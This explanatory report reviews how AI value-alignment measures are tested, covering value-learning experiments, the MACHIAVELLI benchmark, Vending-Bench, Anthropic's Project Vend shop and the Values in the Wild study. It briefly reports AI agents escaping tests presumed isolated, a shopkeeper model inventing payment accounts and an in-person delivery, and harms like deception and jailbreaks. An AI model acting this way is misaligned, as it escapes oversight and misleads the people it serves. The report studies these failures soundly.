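A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. In the experiments, a computer calculated these numbers from the true value function, which the researchers had written themselves, so no human supplied them.

One experiment simulates a firefighter in a burning high-rise. The world has 1,200 states, built from features such as the fire's intensity, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health, and the firefighter can take seven actions. The two values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives whatever the consequences). After training on 10,000 pairs of paths, the learned functions ordered more than 98% of new pairs correctly. The program then inferred the weights of six simulated firefighters from their behaviour, and every weight was within about 0.002 of the true one.

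The other experiment uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned drivers chose the same routes as the original simulated drivers, but the program often got the weights of their values wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so it cannot be determined from the routes alone whether a driver wants to save time or fuel.

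This error would matter for predicting the effect of a new norm. Suppose a higher speed limit makes a motorway 0.2 units faster than the old road but 1 unit worse for fuel, with no difference in comfort. With the true weights, the driver gains 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.13, by taking the motorway. With the learned weights, the driver loses about 0.06, so the program would predict that the driver stays on the old road. The learned weights work only as long as speed and fuel economy are correlated, and a new norm can change that correlation.

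The experiments also gave the program an advantage it would not have in practice. It received the exact frequency with which each simulated agent took each action in each state, instead of observing a limited number of trips.

### Swiss train passengers

The group has one test with real people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The program had to explain the 3,492 choices by three values, which were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

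The travellers never said which routes served which value. The researchers assumed that the faster route was more time-efficient, the cheaper one more cost-efficient, and the one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway more comfortable. The program reproduced every label, which is unsurprising because each label follows from one or two of the numbers it was given.

With a single set of weights for everybody, the program matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. It put almost all the weight on comfort, but this does not show that Swiss passengers care about nothing else. In 28% of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, and the researchers let the program determine which was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it settled these cases in ways that improved its predictions. The program's measure of comfort may therefore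 partly reflect whatever else made people choose a route.

Splitting the travellers into three groups with separate weights raised the match to 84.5%. About 262 travellers fell into a group that prioritises comfort, 88 into one that prioritises time and 38 into one that prioritises cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample. The program had no information about the purpose of the trips, so this pattern is better evidence than the match itself that the groups are meaningful.

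A model without any value labels matched about 96% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. Their method gives up some accuracy for an explanation people can read. The gap in accuracy suggests that an alignment score based on three plausible values and a few weights can miss a noticeable part of what people want, even in a choice this simple.

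### A good match and useless behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for groups to decisions with many steps. It used a smaller firefighter world with 400 states and 15 simulated agents, and a road grid where 28 agents balance reaching a destination against pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride.

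The researchers also tried the method from the train study in these worlds. In the firefighter world, it matched 91.5% of the choices left out of its training data. They then trained agents to act on the learned values and measured how much of the achievable range of professionalism and proximity the agents' behaviour covered. Agents trained on the true values scored 40.5, while those trained on the learned values scored 0.

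An agent that maximises a learned value function looks for the paths with the highest scores, and these may be unlike any path in the training data. As in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to tax rates, a function that fits the data well overall can still score such paths wrongly.

The new method reduces the problem by repeatedly asking the simulated people which of its current agents' paths they prefer. With this feedback, the firefighters' coverage rose to 38.8 and the match to 96.8%. The method did worse on the road grid, where it matched 90.8% of choices overall but misjudged about a quarter of the comparisons about comfort alone. It also found four to six groups there, though the simulation contained 14 different sets of weights.

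| World | Who made the choices | Share of choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, 1,200 states | 6 simulated agents, each with its own weights | 99.2% to 99.6% |
| Shanghai roads, 714 segments | 10 simulated agents, each with its own weights | 95.0% to 99.8% |
| Firefighters, 400 states | 15 simulated agents, in groups | 96.8% |
| Road grid | 28 simulated agents, in groups | 90.8% |
| Swiss train routes | 388 people, in three groups | 84.5% |

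The match is lowest for real people, but the studies differ in too many other ways for this to explain the whole drop. The simulated agents add up values with fixed weights, as the program assumes, whereas the Swiss passengers may not.

None of the three studies checked a score against a deployed system. The train passengers chose between routes on paper, and nobody recorded which trains they took. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that experiments with real data on multi-step decisions have not yet been done, and that it is unclear how far its results generalise to real data.

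### Half a million labelled scenes

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACHIAVELLI, a much larger world with labels fixed in advance. The benchmark has 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. In each scene the agent reads a passage and picks one of the listed actions. It earns points for achievements in the story, such as winning an election or finding a treasure.

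People could not realistically label that many scenes, so Pan and colleagues had language models answer questions about each one, such as whether the player deceives someone, causes physical harm or gains power over others. The researchers report that the resulting labels were more accurate than those of human annotators.

The benchmark measures harm by adding up the labels along the agent's path and comparing the total with that of a player who chooses at random. If random players deceive someone 20 times per game on average and an agent does so 25 times, the agent scores 125 for deception. A score of 100 means the agent is as harmful as a random player, which may be quite harmful in a story full of crime and war.

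Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. They reduced it by instructing language-model agents to behave morally or by penalising actions that a model classified as harmful. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) later steered agents that had already learned to maximise points. A classifier estimated which available actions had a given ethical property, and these estimates shifted the agent's choices without retraining.

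These games, like chess, are closed worlds. An author wrote every scene and every choice, so labelling all the scenes covers everything that can happen, though harms outside the researchers' categories still go unscored. A low harm score shows that an agent picks the less harmful options from a menu, but a real assistant with an email account has to come up with its own options, which can include harmful ones that no author has written down.

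### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Researchers rarely run a similar task both in a simulation and in the real world. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did this with a small retail business.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. A formula determines daily sales from factors such as the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The score is the business's net worth at the end.

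Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, while a human who tried the task once reached $844. The model's results varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with $476, less than it started with. Some runs broke down completely. In one, the model wrongly decided that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

For about a month from March 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. People did the physical work, and customers talked to the model through the office's messaging system. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to a little under $800.

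Much of the trouble came from conversations with customers. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It also charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge.

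The simulated customers were a formula that turned prices into sales, so they could not bargain, make jokes or order something the machine did not stock. In the real shop, customers asked for discounts all the time, which was an unlisted action. With an exit probability close to 1, the error bounds for a computed score would allow almost any result.

Yet one kind of failure in the real shop was foreseeable from the simulation. The model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and around 1 April it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. Similar confusion occurred in the worst simulated runs. The simulation was useful for predicting the model's own weaknesses, which were present in both settings, but not people's behaviour, which the simulation's designers had to supply.

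### What two cases can show

The comparison shows that some events are possible. The single case of the tungsten cube shows that customers may ask for things outside the product range, and that a model may agree to sell them at a loss. A designer can add such requests to the list without knowing how common they are.

However, the comparison cannot be used to explain the difference in profit, because the models, starting money, tools and length of the test also differed. The customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, so they may have asked for more absurd things than ordinary shoppers would. There was also only one real shop, and results across the five simulated runs of the same model varied by far more than the few hundred dollars it lost, so a second month in the same office might have ended quite differently.

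A better experiment would use the same model and tools in both settings, with several shops. The researchers could then replay the real customers' messages in the simulation. If the simulated profits fell to the real level, the missing conversations would probably be the main cause of the gap. If the profits stayed higher, the simulation would be missing something else too.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 on a second phase, which used newer models, added tools for tracking customers and stock, and opened shops in New York and London. The shopkeeper now had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which is a norm in the sense used here. Another AI agent acted as its chief executive. Loss-making weeks became much rarer, but the new model and the new procedures were introduced together, so the improvement cannot be credited to the norm alone.

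New kinds of events kept turning up. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed now, and the agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A simulated shop would need a model of commodity law to include this case. When Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2* in late 2025, it used its experience with real machines to add dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These additions make the simulation more realistic about problems the company had already met.

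A test can also fail to contain an agent. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems from tests presumed to be isolated, as OpenAI describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### Values found in real conversations

Another approach is to look for values in records of people using a system. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild*, using conversations between Anthropic's Claude models and their users. They began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those with mainly factual answers, which left 308,210.

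Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in the AI's replies. A value is any consideration about what is good or right that seems to guide the reply. For example, if a user complains that their job does not match their role and the AI suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency". Claude could use any short label, so nobody had to decide in advance which values existed.

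This produced 3,307 AI values. A clustering program sorted them by similarity into 266 groups, then into 26 larger ones and then into five: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge, such as accuracy), social, protective and personal. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, but three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than about 120 conversations.

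Huang and colleagues also tested which values occur unusually often in which situations. "Healthy boundaries" is typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" is typical of questions about controversial events. In 3.0% of conversations, Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Some of the values were rare and undesirable, and a fixed list of approved values would have had no label for them. These values led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safety training.

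Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations in 98.8% of cases, but an accurate list can still be incomplete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values and also wrote most of the replies, so if it tends to overlook a value when writing, it may also overlook that value when reading.

Under the privacy rules, the researchers discarded any feature that occurred in only one or a few conversations, because it might identify someone. The Good-Turing estimate of how much remains unseen uses the number of features seen only once, so readers cannot tell from the published frequencies how likely the next conversation is to contain a value that is not on the list.

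The method also measures the values the AI expresses rather than the effects of its replies. A reply can show "patient wellbeing" and still contain harmful advice, and the conversation usually ends before anyone finds out. An alignment score is at least meant to assign a value to the outcome. The sample also covers only free and Pro users of Claude.ai, and it leaves out the 56% of conversations that the filter classed as factual, even though a factual answer can have serious effects.

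The figures for humans and for AI are not directly comparable either. The researchers counted a human value only if the user stated it, but counted an AI value even if the reply only implied it. This helps explain why they found no human values in 54.9% of conversations but no AI values in only 1.4%.

These records, like logs of observed paths, cannot replace a forecast of a new norm's effects, so they are best used to check an existing model. An operator could extract values from conversations before and after a rule change and look for any values that the designers had not thought to score.

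### Two kinds of validity

A correct measurement can support a wrong conclusion in several ways. A result may lack external validity, which is the extent to which it holds outside the setting that produced it. The vending machine raises this question because its customers behave differently in the two settings, although money means the same in both. A test may also lack construct validity, which is the extent to which it measures the concept it is named after. For example, the comfort score for Swiss trains may partly measure something other than comfort.

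Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that the evidence needed depends on the claim. A high score on a mathematics benchmark may be good evidence that a model can pass mathematics tests, but weaker evidence that it can reason in general. The score of 0.95 for equality in the simulated tax society can support claims of different strength in the same way:

| Claim | What it requires |
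|---|---|
| The norms lead to low inequality of wealth in the simulation | a correct program and enough simulated paths |
| The norms would lead to low inequality of wealth in a real town | external validity |
| The norms would make a real town equal in the sense its residents care about | external and construct validity |

Published tests of AI often poorly define the concept they are meant to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that many had weaknesses in their definitions, tasks or scoring that undermine the conclusions. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. An alignment score has the advantage that its value function is an explicit formula, which anyone can dispute. But the formula can still define a value poorly. For example, Montes and Sierra's fairness formula ignores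 what happens to law-abiding people.

The Madrid group's measure of agreement suggests a direct test of the value function. The designer could show residents pairs of simulated final states, ask which is more equal or fairer, and count how often their answers match the function's ranking. With 100 independent comparisons and 80% agreement, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The failed firefighters show that the choice of pairs matters. Random states are not enough, because the search for the best norm will end in unusual ones, so the designer should include pairs from the highest-scoring norms.

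Testing external validity requires real outcomes under more than one norm. The operator could run a randomised trial of several norms and compare the real ranking with the simulated one. A simulation that ranked norms at random would have a 1 in 6 chance of getting the order right with three norms, and a 1 in 120 chance with five. Even a correct order would not validate the scores themselves, because a simulation can overrate every norm by the same amount.

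Such a trial is easiest on online platforms because they already record what users do and can apply different rules to different groups. A town can rarely apply different tax laws to different residents, but it could compare the forecast with the results in places that have already adopted a similar tax. Those places may differ from the town in ways that also affect equality.
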